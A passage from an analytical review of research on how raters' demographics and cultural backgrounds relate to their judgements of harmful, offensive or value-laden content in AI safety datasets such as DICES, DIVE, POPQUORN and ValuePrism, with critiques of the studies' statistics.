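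The method works even with few raters per comment because it combines all the comments that target the same group. But researchers have to decide in advance which comments belong together. For ValuePrism, they could group claims about property or obedience to the law and test whether conservatives respond differently to each kind, but they would miss any disagreement that didn't follow those categories.

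### Cultural background in eight safety datasets

Saakyan and colleagues used multilevel models to test whether raters' cultural zones help predict safety ratings. Their basic model included only differences between raters and between items. They then added either demographics (age and gender, plus ethnicity where available) or cultural zone, and checked whether the fit improved by more than chance. They also measured how much each addition reduced rater variance, which is how much raters differ in overall strictness.

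The analysis also covered three datasets besides the five described earlier. In CulturalFrames, raters judged stereotypes in AI-generated images. In CREHate, raters from five countries judged toxic posts. In Severity, people in eight countries rated how upsetting 66 kinds of harmful content are.

| Dataset | Cut in rater variance from demographics | Cut in rater variance from cultural zone |
|---|---|---|
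| DIVE | 8.90% | 2.56% |
| CulturalFrames | 4.43% (not significant) | 18.43% |
| PRISM | 2.73% | 1.42% |
| DICES-990 | 7.41% | 7.61% |
| NLPositionality | 10.52% (not significant) | 1.72% (not significant) |
| D3 | 0.80% | 5.22% |
| CREHate | 5.58% | 0.40% (not significant) |
| Severity | 1.59% | 3.26% |
| Average | 5.25% | 5.08% |

Both additions significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, but the improvements are small. About 95% of the variation in strictness remains between people with the same demographics or cultural zone. The average share explained by cultural zone also depends heavily on CulturalFrames, and falls to about 3.2% without it. In CulturalFrames, raters from each culture judged a separate set of images, so differences between raters may partly reflect differences between images.

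Saakyan and colleagues added cultural zone to a model that already included demographics, which improved the fit in six of eight datasets and reduced rater variance by an average of 4.64% across all eight. Two of those six, D3 and CulturalFrames, lack data on ethnicity, so cultural zone may be standing in for it there. The researchers also tested whether the effects of demographics differ between zones, for example whether young women in Latin America depart from their zone's average in the same way as young women elsewhere. They found clear evidence of such differences only in D3, which has the most ratings and balances age and gender within each zone, so it may be the only dataset large and balanced enough to detect them.

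None of these models includes a group-by-item term. They can show that one zone is stricter than another on average, but they would show no difference between the groups in the two-item example. The figures of about 5% therefore don't measure how much cultures disagree about particular items.

### Items that only one cultural group finds unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues devised a sensitivity score for individual items. They sorted raters into four quadrants by whether their country's values are more traditional or secular, and whether those values emphasise survival or self-expression. Calculating an item's score takes four steps.

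1. Count the raters in each quadrant and how many called the item unsafe. On most graded scales, any rating worse than "completely safe" counts as unsafe.
2. Drop any quadrant with fewer than three raters, or whose raters all share one gender or age group (or ethnicity, in some datasets).
3. For each remaining quadrant, estimate the probability *H* that a majority of its wider population would call the item unsafe. The calculation starts from the assumption that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely and updates on the votes.
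4. Multiply one quadrant's *H* by 1 − *H* for each of the others. The result is the probability that this quadrant alone finds the item unsafe, if the quadrants' estimates are independent.

Saakyan and colleagues call an item culturally sensitive if its score exceeds 0.5 for one quadrant. One example in CREHate is a post that praises Uganda for fighting "violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expression countries called it harmful, which gives an *H* of about 0.96. Only one of five from secular, survival countries did, for an *H* of about 0.11. For these two quadrants alone, the score is 0.96 × (1 − 0.11), or about 0.86.

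Saakyan and colleagues could compute scores for six datasets, and on average about 10% of the items were culturally sensitive. The rate was between 10.9% and 13.9% in the four large datasets, 3.0% in Severity, and 11.1% in NLPositionality, where it represents one item out of nine. They conclude that without culturally varied raters, about 10% of unsafe items could be missed, but their figure is a share of all items, including safe ones. It also combines the items that each quadrant would flag alone, whereas a developer who left out one quadrant would miss only that quadrant's items. In D3, a developer would miss 289 of 4,453 items (6.5%) by leaving out the traditional, survival quadrant, but only 12 by leaving out the secular, survival quadrant.

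Some items were probably flagged by chance. If three raters from one quadrant split two to one in favour of "unsafe" and three from another all say "safe", the score is 0.64 and the item counts as culturally sensitive. Larger groups don't remove the problem when opinion is evenly divided. Suppose half the people in each of two quadrants find an item unsafe. With eight raters from each, roughly what D3 has, the method would still flag the item about 26% of the time. If 30% in each found it unsafe, the figure would be about 9%. Shuffling the raters' quadrants would show how many of the flags could be due to chance, but Saakyan and colleagues don't report such a test.

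The average rate falls to 3.4% with a stricter cutoff of 0.7 and to 0.4% with a cutoff of 0.9. A few raters per quadrant can seldom produce a high score even when a difference is real, so these low rates don't mean that cultures rarely disagree.

The score also misses some differences. If 10% of one quadrant and 30% of another rate an item unsafe, the majority in both rates it safe, so the score will usually be low. An item that two quadrants rate unsafe and two rate safe isn't counted either, although it divides the raters more evenly. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that the quadrants crudely group countries with very different values, and that age, gender or ethnicity could still explain some of the gaps.

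Even a real gap doesn't show that the stricter group is right. Another flagged comment, from D3, criticises the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional, self-expression countries found it offensive, and none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did. A developer who always sided with the stricter quadrant would suppress criticism of a church. Saakyan and colleagues warn that this practice could lead to censorship. Recording both judgements would suit a pluralist dataset better.

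### How many raters a 20-point gap requires

The number of raters needed per group to detect a gap on one item, with 80% power at the .05 level, is roughly:

*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a difference between rates of 90% and 70% requires 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.04, or about 59 people per group. For rates of 60% and 40%, it requires about 94, because answers vary more when opinion is closely divided. Testing all 683 ValuePrism claims with a Bonferroni correction would raise the 59 to about 173.

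Most datasets fall far short of this. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has about four raters per comment in total, although 70 reference comments have more than 200 each. CREHate averages 26 per item, or about five from each country, and DICES-990 averages 52, or about 26 per country. Severity is the exception, with 742 ratings per item, or about 93 per country, but it has only 66 items. Saakyan and colleagues accept as few as three raters per quadrant, which is too few for an ordinary significance test on one item. Even if all three raters in one group said yes and all three in another said no, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of .10.

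On average, about 20 liberals and 10 conservatives judged each of the six ValuePrism claims in the table. With those numbers, the survey had 80% power to detect a gap between the two groups on a single claim only if the gap was about 43 points or more. It could show even less about smaller groups, since a typical claim would have had about three bisexual judges.

Sorensen and colleagues could still use their existing survey answers to learn whether differences between liberals and conservatives on individual claims are common, although not which claims have them. If 80% of people accept each claim, chance alone produces gaps of about 15 points between 20 liberals and 10 conservatives. If true gaps also vary by 10 points, the average squared gap rises by about 40%. Over 683 claims, that rise would be easy to distinguish from chance, even after some allowance for the same people having judged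 many claims.

Identifying which claims divide liberals and conservatives would take a follow-up survey. Researchers could select the 50 claims with the largest gaps and put them to new annotators, because the original answers would exaggerate the gaps on claims chosen for having large ones. After correcting for 50 tests, they would need about 130 liberals and 130 conservatives per claim to detect gaps of 20 points. Sorensen and colleagues paid about $3,560 for their 31,000 judgements, and at that rate the follow-up would cost about $1,500. Comparing two groups on every item in ValuePrism, with 59 people from each group and no correction, would cost about $3 million.

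Language models have so far helped only a little in choosing which items to follow up. Saakyan and colleagues trained two models to distinguish D3's culturally sensitive items from those that every quadrant considered safe. The better one had an F1 score, which reflects both how many sensitive items a model finds and how many of its flags are correct, of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for flagging everything. Models trained on D3 also did not reliably identify the sensitive items in DICES-990 and CREHate, so a developer with a new dataset would need human ratings first.

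## Where studies find group differences and where they do not

Groups' average answers differed little in the ValuePrism survey, but studies of harmful or offensive content have often reported larger gaps. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2023) analyses the DICES ratings, in which 252 people in the United States and India judged the safety of 1,340 chatbot conversations. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presents POPQUORN, which contains 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people sampled to match the US population by sex, age and race. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh et al., 2025) presents DIVE, which contains 637 people's ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images, and calls demographics "a crucial proxy" for diverse viewpoints on image safety.

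Other researchers have found small gaps between groups, or gaps that reverse from one dataset to the next. Some of the conflict comes from differences in what people judged and how researchers asked them, and some from differences in statistical methods.

### Race and harmful content

In one DICES conversation, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answers "Great!" Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence explain the gap, which seems likely. But they chose the conversation as an illustration. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about .025, so chance alone would produce about nine gaps this unlikely among the 350 conversations in that part of DICES.

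The researchers analysed the whole dataset using a multilevel model with separate terms for raters and conversations. Each rater had answered 16 to 24 safety questions about a conversation, and one "unsafe" answer made the overall rating unsafe. Race by itself had no clear effect, except among seven raters whom the researchers had merged into a category called "other" to protect their anonymity. These raters were an estimated 2.6 times more likely than white raters to give a rating other than "safe". Four of them were Middle Eastern or North African, one identified as "other" and two preferred not to state their race. The seven had no background in common, so the result illustrates how a few strict individuals can look like a group difference.

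Rastogi and colleagues did find differences by race alone. Their raters used a five-point scale to score how harmful they found each image and the prompt behind it, and how harmful they thought others would find it. The researchers then estimated the chance that a rating from one group is higher than a rating from another, counting ties as half. This chance is 50% if the groups don't differ. When raters gave their own view of the harm, Black raters' scores had a 57% chance of being higher than white raters' scores, the largest gap between any two ethnic groups. If the scores followed a bell curve, the gap would be about a quarter of a standard deviation.

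The later re-analysis by Saakyan and colleagues supports the finding that demographics matter in DIVE, even after allowing for differences between individual raters.

Group differences also depended on the kind of image. Rastogi and colleagues simulated small safety reviews by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and counted the images that only one side would flag. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, Black, Latinx and South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 that other raters would have passed as safe. White raters would have missed 17 bias cases that the rest flagged.

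These counts are less reliable than they look. Each image had about 32 ratings, so only about six came from any one ethnic group. Repeatedly drawing five of those six mostly returns the same people, so it can't show whether other members of the group would agree with them. A useful benchmark would be the number of images that six randomly chosen raters would flag and others would not.

In POPQUORN, 262 people rated how offensive they found 1,500 Reddit comments, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each comment received 8.7 ratings on average. After allowing for differences between comments, Pei and Jurgens estimate that Black annotators rated comments 0.29 points higher than white annotators did and 0.18 points higher than Asian annotators did.

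However, their model includes no term for the individual annotator, so its standard errors are too small. If ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.2 after controlling for the comment being rated, the true standard errors are about 3.3 times the published ones. The gap between Black and Asian annotators, which has a published p-value below .001, would then be only slightly larger than its standard error. The differences may be real, but the published p-values greatly overstate the evidence for them.

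Pei and Jurgens also compared each group's ratings with the same comments' scores in Ruddit, an earlier dataset. White annotators' average ratings correlated at .66 with the Ruddit scores, compared with about .4 for Black and Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens infer that Ruddit's annotators were probably white.

Group size is a simpler explanation. About four in five of the annotators were white, so a typical comment had about seven ratings from white annotators and one from a Black annotator. An average of seven ratings is less noisy than a single rating and will correlate better with almost any outside score. POPQUORN's annotators agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29), so using one rating instead of seven would by itself reduce a correlation of .66 to between .4 and .5. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence about who labelled Ruddit.

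### Gender and age

Evidence on gender is mixed, even for harmful content. In DIVE, women's harm scores for images were higher than men's with a probability of 55%. In POPQUORN, women rated comments 0.02 points less offensive than men did, but the difference was not significant.

POPQUORN's result is better evidence that men and women give nearly equal ratings than most null results are. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.06 to 0.01 with the printed standard error, and from about −0.13 to 0.09 if that error is 3.3 times too small. Even the wider interval stays within 0.15 points of zero on the five-point scale, so men and women would count as equivalent at that margin. The 2023 DICES analysis falls in between. Homan and colleagues put the chance that men and women differ at all at 89%, and the chance that the difference is large at 38%.

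For age, the studies don't agree on the pattern. POPQUORN's annotators aged 60 to 64 rated comments 0.31 points more offensive than those aged 18 to 25 did, but annotators between 25 and 39 rated them 0.14 to 0.19 points less offensive. A regression that looks only for a steady rise or fall with age, like the one Sorensen and colleagues used for ValuePrism, could miss a pattern that dips and then rises. (Their analysis of variance had a better chance of catching it.)

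Homan and colleagues describe age as a strong predictor of safety ratings in DICES but contradict themselves about the direction. They write in one passage that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, and in another that younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. The result is of little use until someone checks the direction against the data.

Rastogi and colleagues report a statistically significant gap by age in DIVE (p < .01), but it is tiny. On the question about personal harm, the two generations furthest apart were Gen Z (aged 18 to 27) and Gen X (44 and over), and Gen Z's scores were higher with a probability of 50.3%. The significance is also puzzling because, with about 10,700 responses per generation, the standard error should be about 0.4 percentage points, more than the 0.3 points by which the figure exceeds 50%. The researchers adjusted their tests for image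 topic and other demographics, which may explain the mismatch. Either way, a developer could safely ignore a gap this small.

### Combinations of categories

In DICES, race mattered more in combination with other characteristics. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to give a rating other than "safe", while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe. A single "Asian" category would have hidden both results.

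The result for South Asian women may partly reflect where they live. Homan and colleagues' model included race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection, but not country, and many of the South Asian raters were probably in India. The result for East Asian women is based on few raters, since the dataset has only 24 in its "Asian" category, including men.

Homan and colleagues estimated that the chance of an Indigenous rater calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for those they considered extreme. That is a difference of 33 percentage points, compared with 11 for white raters. Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education were an estimated 3.12 times more likely than white raters to report content as unsafe. The researchers believe nobody had studied Indigenous raters in this way before.

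The study had ten Indigenous raters. The 95% interval for the education result runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are compatible with a slightly lower rate than white raters' and with one many times higher. The data therefore don't justify Homan and colleagues' description of education as "clearly linked" to Indigenous raters' reports. As they acknowledge, the ten raters also came from very different Indigenous cultures.

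Homan and colleagues note that adding combinations left the model's overall predictive power about the same. They still prefer the version with combinations because it can reveal patterns within a racial group. That's reasonable for exploration, but a pattern found this way needs a new sample of raters to confirm it.

Rastogi and colleagues designed DIVE to compare demographic groups, recruiting 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. They used the Group Association Index, which is above 1 when members of a group agree more with one another than with outsiders. Black raters scored 1.12 overall, but the index varied by generation, at 1.39 for Gen Z, 1.30 for millennials and 1.06 for Gen X.

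Rastogi and colleagues conclude from results like these that narrower groups are more cohesive than broad ones. Their figures support this for younger Black raters but not in general. They tabulate 31 pairs of categories, such as Latinx women or Gen X men, and only the results for the two groups of younger Black raters remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Eight pairs scored below 1, and Latinx and East Asian members of Gen X had the lowest scores, at 0.83.

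### Small gaps in everyday advice

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, collected judgements about ordinary dilemmas instead of harmful content. In one, a manager who is as afraid of layoffs as the rest of the team wonders whether to admit it. A language model wrote the dilemmas from psychological questionnaire items. Each dilemma offers two actions, one showing more empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness or impulsiveness than the other. For each of 2,262 dilemmas, ten people from a pool of 550 raters, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, judged which action was preferable.

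Taubenfeld and colleagues call this framework STAR and use it mainly to compare people with language models, but they also report how often each demographic group chose the action that showed a given trait. Women and men differed by at most two percentage points on any of the four traits, and raters from England and the United States differed by at most four points. The researchers conclude that these rates were consistent across nationality, age and gender.

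Answers look less consistent between two age groups. Raters aged 18 to 34 chose the more empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54. This gap would be about three standard errors if every answer came from a different person, but each rater gave about 42 answers on average, so the real uncertainty is greater. Taubenfeld and colleagues treat this six-point gap as stability, while Rastogi and colleagues report a 0.3-point departure from 50% as a significant difference. The conclusions alone would mislead readers about which gap is larger.

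Because these rates are averages, they don't show whether groups disagreed about particular dilemmas. They don't cover race either, so they can't confirm or contradict the findings on race in DICES, DIVE and POPQUORN.

### When the comparison is with a language model

*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2025) examined about 220,000 annotations from five datasets of offensive language, including POPQUORN, NLPositionality and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The researchers asked three language models, all since superseded, to label the same texts and measured how well their labels matched those of men, women and four ethnic groups.

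Measuring how closely a model agrees with each group does not show whether the groups agree with each other. Suppose a model rates a comment 3 out of 5, while every Black annotator rates it 4 and every white annotator rates it 2. The model is one point from each group, so this measure shows no bias, although the groups are two points apart.

With that caveat, the study shows the risk of relying on one dataset. All three models' labels correlated slightly better with women's labels than with men's in four datasets, and slightly better with men's in the fifth. They also tended to match Hispanic annotators' labels better than white annotators' in one dataset and worse in two others. The only difference that appeared in all five datasets was that the models' labels correlated less well with Black annotators' labels than with white annotators'.

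Group size could be inflating that difference, as it probably did in the comparison between POPQUORN and Ruddit. Alipour and colleagues averaged each group's labels for a text before computing the correlation, and white annotators outnumbered Black annotators in all five datasets. The gap was small when they analysed single annotations, which avoids the problem. Their estimate, after controlling for other factors, implies that a model that matched a white annotator's label 60% of the time would match a similar Black annotator's label about 57% of the time.

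The other factors predicted matches much better than demographics did. A model with only gender, ethnicity and dataset had a pseudo-R² of 0.015, on a scale where 0 means that it explains nothing. Adding the following factors raised this to 0.213:

- the difficulty of the text, meaning how much its annotators disagreed;
- the annotator's sensitivity, meaning how offensive they found the text compared with others who rated it;
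- how closely the annotator agreed with others of the same gender and ethnicity;
- the label that the annotator gave.

Alipour and colleagues conclude that features of the annotation process account for more of the variation than demographic traits do. This is true of their data, but the comparison favors the process features because all four factors are calculated from people's labels, and three use the annotator's own label for the same text. Such measures will almost always be better than the annotator's race at predicting whether the label matches a model's. Race may also affect labels partly through sensitivity, if experience of racism makes some people quicker to see a comment as offensive.

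Most of the demographic differences remained after these factors were added to the model. The estimated gap between Black and white annotators grew, and the gap between Asian and white annotators shrank but stayed significant. Only the result for Hispanic annotators lost significance.

### Testing explanations for the split

The gaps are easier to compare on a common scale, so the table converts the ValuePrism and STAR results to the probability that Rastogi and colleagues use. For yes-or-no answers, this probability is 50% plus half the difference between two groups' rates. For example, Black annotators agreed with ValuePrism's items 1.2 percentage points more often than white annotators, which converts to 50.6%. In both, a "higher" answer is a yes, or a choice of the action that shows the trait.

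| Dataset and question | Chance that a woman's answer is higher than a man's | Chance that a Black rater's answer is higher than a white rater's |
|---|---|---|
| ValuePrism: do you agree? | 50.5% | 50.6% |
| STAR: which action is preferable? | 49% to 50%, depending on the trait | Not reported |
| DIVE: how harmful do you find this? | 55% | 57% |
| DIVE: how harmful would others find this? | 52% | 53% |

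**Number of ratings.** Study size doesn't explain why DIVE and ValuePrism have different results, although larger studies can detect smaller gaps. DIVE has about 32,000 responses from 637 people, and the ValuePrism survey has about 31,000 from 613. ValuePrism also has more ratings per item (45) than DIVE (32) or POPQUORN's offensiveness task (8.7).

ValuePrism's survey was large enough to rule out average gaps like DIVE's. A probability of 57% corresponds to a 14-point gap in yes-or-no answers, and 55% to a 10-point gap. Even with the standard errors Sorensen and colleagues printed, which are too large, the 90% intervals for ValuePrism extend only to 9.0 points for race and 6.8 points for gender. The average gaps were therefore smaller in ValuePrism, although gaps on individual items may not have been.

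DIVE provides the best evidence on how group differences change when raters judge others' reactions instead of giving their own, because the same people did both for the same images. The gap between Black and white raters fell from 7 points above an even chance to 3, and the gap between women and men fell from 5 to 2. This supports the suspicion that asking whether a value is reasonable, as Sorensen and colleagues did in their quality check, hides group differences.

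Question wording doesn't explain the small gaps in the main ValuePrism survey, where annotators gave their own views. STAR's raters also gave their own opinions. If wording were the main reason for the split, the results from these two datasets should look more like those from DIVE's first question than those from its second.

There is reasonable evidence that people react more strongly when content targets their own group. Sachdeva and colleagues found this for hate speech. According to Homan and colleagues, Sap and colleagues found that raters' demographics and attitudes were related to whether they flagged anti-Black social media posts as offensive, but less closely related to how they judged vulgar posts or posts in African-American English. DIVE's simulations are consistent with this, since Black, Latinx and South Asian raters stood out in the "bias" category.

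But groups can also differ on items that have nothing to do with them. In another POPQUORN task, 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 work emails. Black annotators' ratings were 0.19 points higher than Asian annotators', almost the same as the gap for offensive comments. People with a college degree rated the emails 0.15 points less polite than people who had only finished high school did, although education made no significant difference to ratings of offensiveness. These estimates have the same problem with standard errors as the others in POPQUORN, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

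People from different groups may agree on broad values but disagree about which images or remarks cause harm. The small group differences in ValuePrism and the larger ones in DIVE fit this explanation. In DICES, Indigenous raters reacted more strongly than white raters as conversations became more harmful, which also fits, but this result depends on ten people.

The idea remains a conjecture because the datasets differ in too many other ways. STAR's dilemmas are concrete and produced small gaps, so concreteness alone can't be what matters. POPQUORN's emails are mostly harmless, yet ratings of them still differed by race and education. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to ask the same people about both kinds of item. For example, they could show DIVE's raters an image that stereotypes a religion, along with the claim that respect for religion counts against making it.

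How researchers choose items may partly explain why some studies find group differences and others do not. Rastogi and colleagues selected their 1,000 images from a collection of more than 6,000 and gave priority to those on which earlier raters had split evenly. Pei and Jurgens sampled more heavily from comments of middling offensiveness because they expected annotators' backgrounds to matter most there. Sorensen and colleagues didn't select ValuePrism's survey items for disagreement, and annotators accepted 81% of them.

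Groups have more room to differ on borderline items, so the differences in DIVE are probably larger than they would be on a random set of images. No comparison of the same groups on borderline and ordinary images is available, so how much larger is unknown. Borderline items are still a sensible place for a developer to look to find out whose judgement matters.

Groups can give different answers without disagreeing about values. In POPQUORN's reading task, 459 people answered questions by highlighting words in a passage. The answers had a standard key, yet scores differed by race, age and education. On a scale from 0 to 1, people with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher than people with only a high school education. Pei and Jurgens link such gaps to unequal schooling and economic opportunity.

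The same could happen when people judge value claims. Members of one group may say yes less often to a long sentence about property rights because they found it hard to follow, not because they reject the right. DIVE's raters could choose "unsure" when they lacked context, and they left 5,372 comments explaining their ratings. A reader of those comments may be able to tell confusion from disagreement, which isn't possible from the scores alone.

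## How far demographics predict a person's judgements

In DIVE, a Black rater's harm score had a 57% chance of being higher than a white rater's. Even if that difference is entirely real, anyone who used race to guess which of the two raters gave the higher score would be wrong 43% of the time. A real group difference may therefore hardly help to predict one member's answer. This limits both what a developer learns by recruiting a few people from each background and how well a language model can stand in for people missing from the pool.

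### Two groups with overlapping agreement rates

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups judge a set of contested claims. The first group accepts 64% of the claims on average, and the second accepts 58%. Within each group, individual acceptance rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. The six-point gap has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so it is far too large to be due to chance.

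A randomly chosen member of the first group will have a higher agreement rate than a randomly chosen member of the second about 61% of the time. The group averages would have to differ by about 14 points for that figure to reach 75%.

*R*², the share of variation that a predictor explains, is low too. Each group's average lies three points from the overall average of 61%, so:

*R*² = 3² / (3² + 15²) = 9 / 234 ≈ .038

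In this example, group membership explains about 4% of the variation in people's agreement rates. Someone who knows nothing about a person would do best to guess an agreement rate of 61%, and would typically be off by 15.3 points. Learning the person's group reduces the typical error to 15.0 points. Learning their answer to one randomly chosen claim instead reduces it more, to about 14.5 points, and learning 50 of their answers reduces it to about 6.

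### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what an individual is like from their group's average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to a 1950 paper by W. S. Robinson and applies it to annotators. In one of its examples, white annotators may be more likely on average to label African-American Vernacular English as toxic, but this doesn't mean that every white annotator is.

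A group's average is a valid starting point for predicting a member's judgement. If a developer knows only that someone belongs to the first group in the example above, 64% is the best guess. But it is a mistake to treat that guess as a fact about the person, for example by taking one member's answers as the group's view or by assuming that a new recruit will express that view.

### Real groups compared with random groups

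Orlikowski and colleagues trained three kinds of model to test whether demographic information helps predict how particular people will label a text. Their sample, drawn from a larger dataset, contained 111,780 toxicity ratings of Twitter, Reddit and 4chan comments by 5,002 Americans, about 22 each. They counted ratings of 2 or more on a 0-to-4 scale as "toxic", which covered 70% of the ratings.

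- **Individuals only.** One shared language model reads the comment, and a separate final layer for each annotator turns the result into a prediction of that annotator's label.
- **Real groups.** Between the shared model and the annotators' own layers, the researchers added a layer for each demographic group. All women share one layer, for example, and all men another.
- **Random groups.** The researchers kept the extra layers but shuffled the annotators among them, with the groups at about their original sizes.

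The random groups serve as a control, because extra layers give a model more capacity and might improve it even if demographics didn't help predict judgements. If demographics do help, a model should perform better with demographic groups than with random ones.

They did not. The table shows macro F1 scores, which average a model's F1 scores for the "toxic" and "non-toxic" labels. A model that always predicts "toxic" scores about 41.

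| Annotators | Individuals only | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 65 or older | 63.3 | 64.7 | 62.8 |
| Bachelor's degree | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| Some college, no degree | 58.7 | 59.4 | 60.0 |

The model with random groups had the highest average score for most groups. The model with real groups gained 1.4 points among people aged 65 or older, but scores for that group varied by about two points from run to run. Orlikowski and colleagues report no statistically significant differences overall, but their appendix lists significant differences for a few groups in one or two of 12 test rounds, too few to change the conclusion.

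The experiment shows only that demographics add little when a model has already been trained on a person's earlier ratings, as every model here was. Those ratings probably already reflect any effect of the person's age or education, as the researchers themselves point out. They also tested one attribute at a time and did not test race, which showed the largest gaps in DIVE. The comments covered toxicity in general, and the researchers expect demographics to help more where comments are about the groups in question.

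### Predicting people a model has never seen

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) later tested combinations of attributes and new annotators. It combined five datasets containing a total of 147,648 annotations by 2,614 people. Two contain POPQUORN's ratings of offensiveness and politeness, a third is DICES-350, and the others contain ratings of how intimate or how positive tweets are.

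The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024, to predict each person's rating of a text. One version received only the text. The others also received the person's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary number identifying them, or both. They trained each version 30 times to separate real gains from luck.

They first tested the models on new texts rated by people whose other ratings had been in the training data. Demographics improved the predictions on all five tasks, but the identifying number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number brought no substantial further gain. (The paper charts these gains without listing exact scores.)

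The researchers then tested the models on people who had not appeared in training, so their identifying numbers were of no use. Demographics could still have helped if the models had learned how groups such as older women or Black graduates tend to rate texts, but the gain over using the text alone was negligible.

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that demographics had helped with familiar people because a detailed profile can identify an individual. In the offensiveness data, 17 annotators were white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree. The model can use his profile to match him to his earlier ratings without learning anything about Black men in their sixties. To test this, they compared annotators with unique profiles to those with the most common ones. Demographics helped considerably with the unique profiles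 but made no consistent or substantial difference for the common ones.

The paper acknowledges that people with rare profiles may instead have had experiences that shape their judgements more strongly, and that a dataset with only one such person can't show whether others with the same profile would answer alike. It still considers it more likely that the profiles helped prediction by identifying individual annotators, since actual ID numbers helped even more.

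Small samples may also be part of the explanation. In the test on new people, the model was trained on only 86 annotators for safety and 183 for offensiveness. But the dataset of positive and negative tweets had 1,036 annotators for training and still showed almost no gain, so small samples can't be the whole explanation.

Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that there may be little to learn from annotators' demographics. They cite Hu and Collier (2024), who found that annotators' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in ratings across several language datasets.

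### Demographics, earlier ratings and written values

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* tests demographics more fairly, because it compares them directly with other information about people the model has never seen. The researchers trained a model on half of the raters in each dataset and tested it on the other half. For each person in the second half, they used some ratings as background and had the model predict the rest.

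The model received one of several kinds of information about the person, including a list of demographic answers, the background ratings themselves, and a value profile. The value profile was a short description of the person's likely values that another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote from the background ratings. A profile might describe someone who tolerates blunt language but reacts strongly to overt hate speech. The table shows the percentage of ratings the model predicted correctly.

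| Dataset | What people judged | No information | Demographics | Value profile | Earlier ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Questions in a US opinion survey | 52.0 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 62.3 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Toxicity of online comments | 70.5 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 76.3 |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 71.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| Habermas-Likert | Political statements in the UK | 24.8 | 25.3 | 25.8 | 27.9 |
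| PRISM | Which chatbot answer is better | 56.6 | 58.6 | 60.4 | 58.0 |

The last two datasets are small and their results are noisy. (The table omits ValuePrism, whose "raters" in this study are not people.)

Demographics raised the model's accuracy in predicting people's answers by nine points on OpinionQA, by 0.2 points on the toxicity comments and not at all on DICES-990. Demographics also raised the log probability that the model gave to people's actual answers by 81% as much as earlier ratings did on OpinionQA, but by only about 4% as much on the toxicity comments and 2% on DICES-990.

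On OpinionQA, a full demographic record predicted a person's answers about as well as 8 to 16 of their earlier answers. On the other two large datasets, a single earlier rating predicted better than the full record. For toxicity, one rating raised accuracy to 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for 18 demographic facts.

Almost all of the gain on OpinionQA came from politics. Political ideology alone raised accuracy from 52.0% to 59.2%, and party alone raised it to 57.1%. Accuracy was 53.7% with religion, 52.5% with race, and 52.1% with either sex or education. Someone who calls herself conservative has already described some of her values, so the gain attributed to demographics comes partly from asking people about their views. A developer who diversified a pool by race and sex but not politics would have little reason to expect a wider range of opinions on these questions.

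The model also learned from far more raters in OpinionQA (about 5,000) than in the toxicity data (about 430) or DICES-990 (about 80). It might therefore have missed subtle effects of age or race on safety ratings. However, even in OpinionQA, race raised accuracy by only half a point.

The DICES-990 results suggest that a rater's strictness matters more for safety ratings than demographics do. The researchers sorted raters into groups by the value profile that best predicted their ratings. Two groups, which differed mainly in how easily their members found a conversation toxic, preserved 60% of the information in people's earlier ratings. When the researchers used four groups, each had almost the same demographic make-up, so there were strict and lenient raters of every age and race.

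The comparison favors value profiles in one way, because Gemini wrote them from the person's own ratings of the same kind of material, whereas the demographic answers came from a separate questionnaire. A fairer comparison would test demographics against descriptions that people gave of their values before they rated anything.

### What annotator traits explain in PluriHarms

*PluriHarms* collected psychological traits as well as demographic ones. Its 100 American participants, recruited on Prolific, each rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Many requests were deliberately borderline, such as a question about which objects the academic literature on self-harm mentions most often. Participants also answered questionnaires about their values, moral concerns, empathy, imagination and knowledge of AI. The researchers condensed these answers into three psychological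 factors, which they combined with ten demographic traits.

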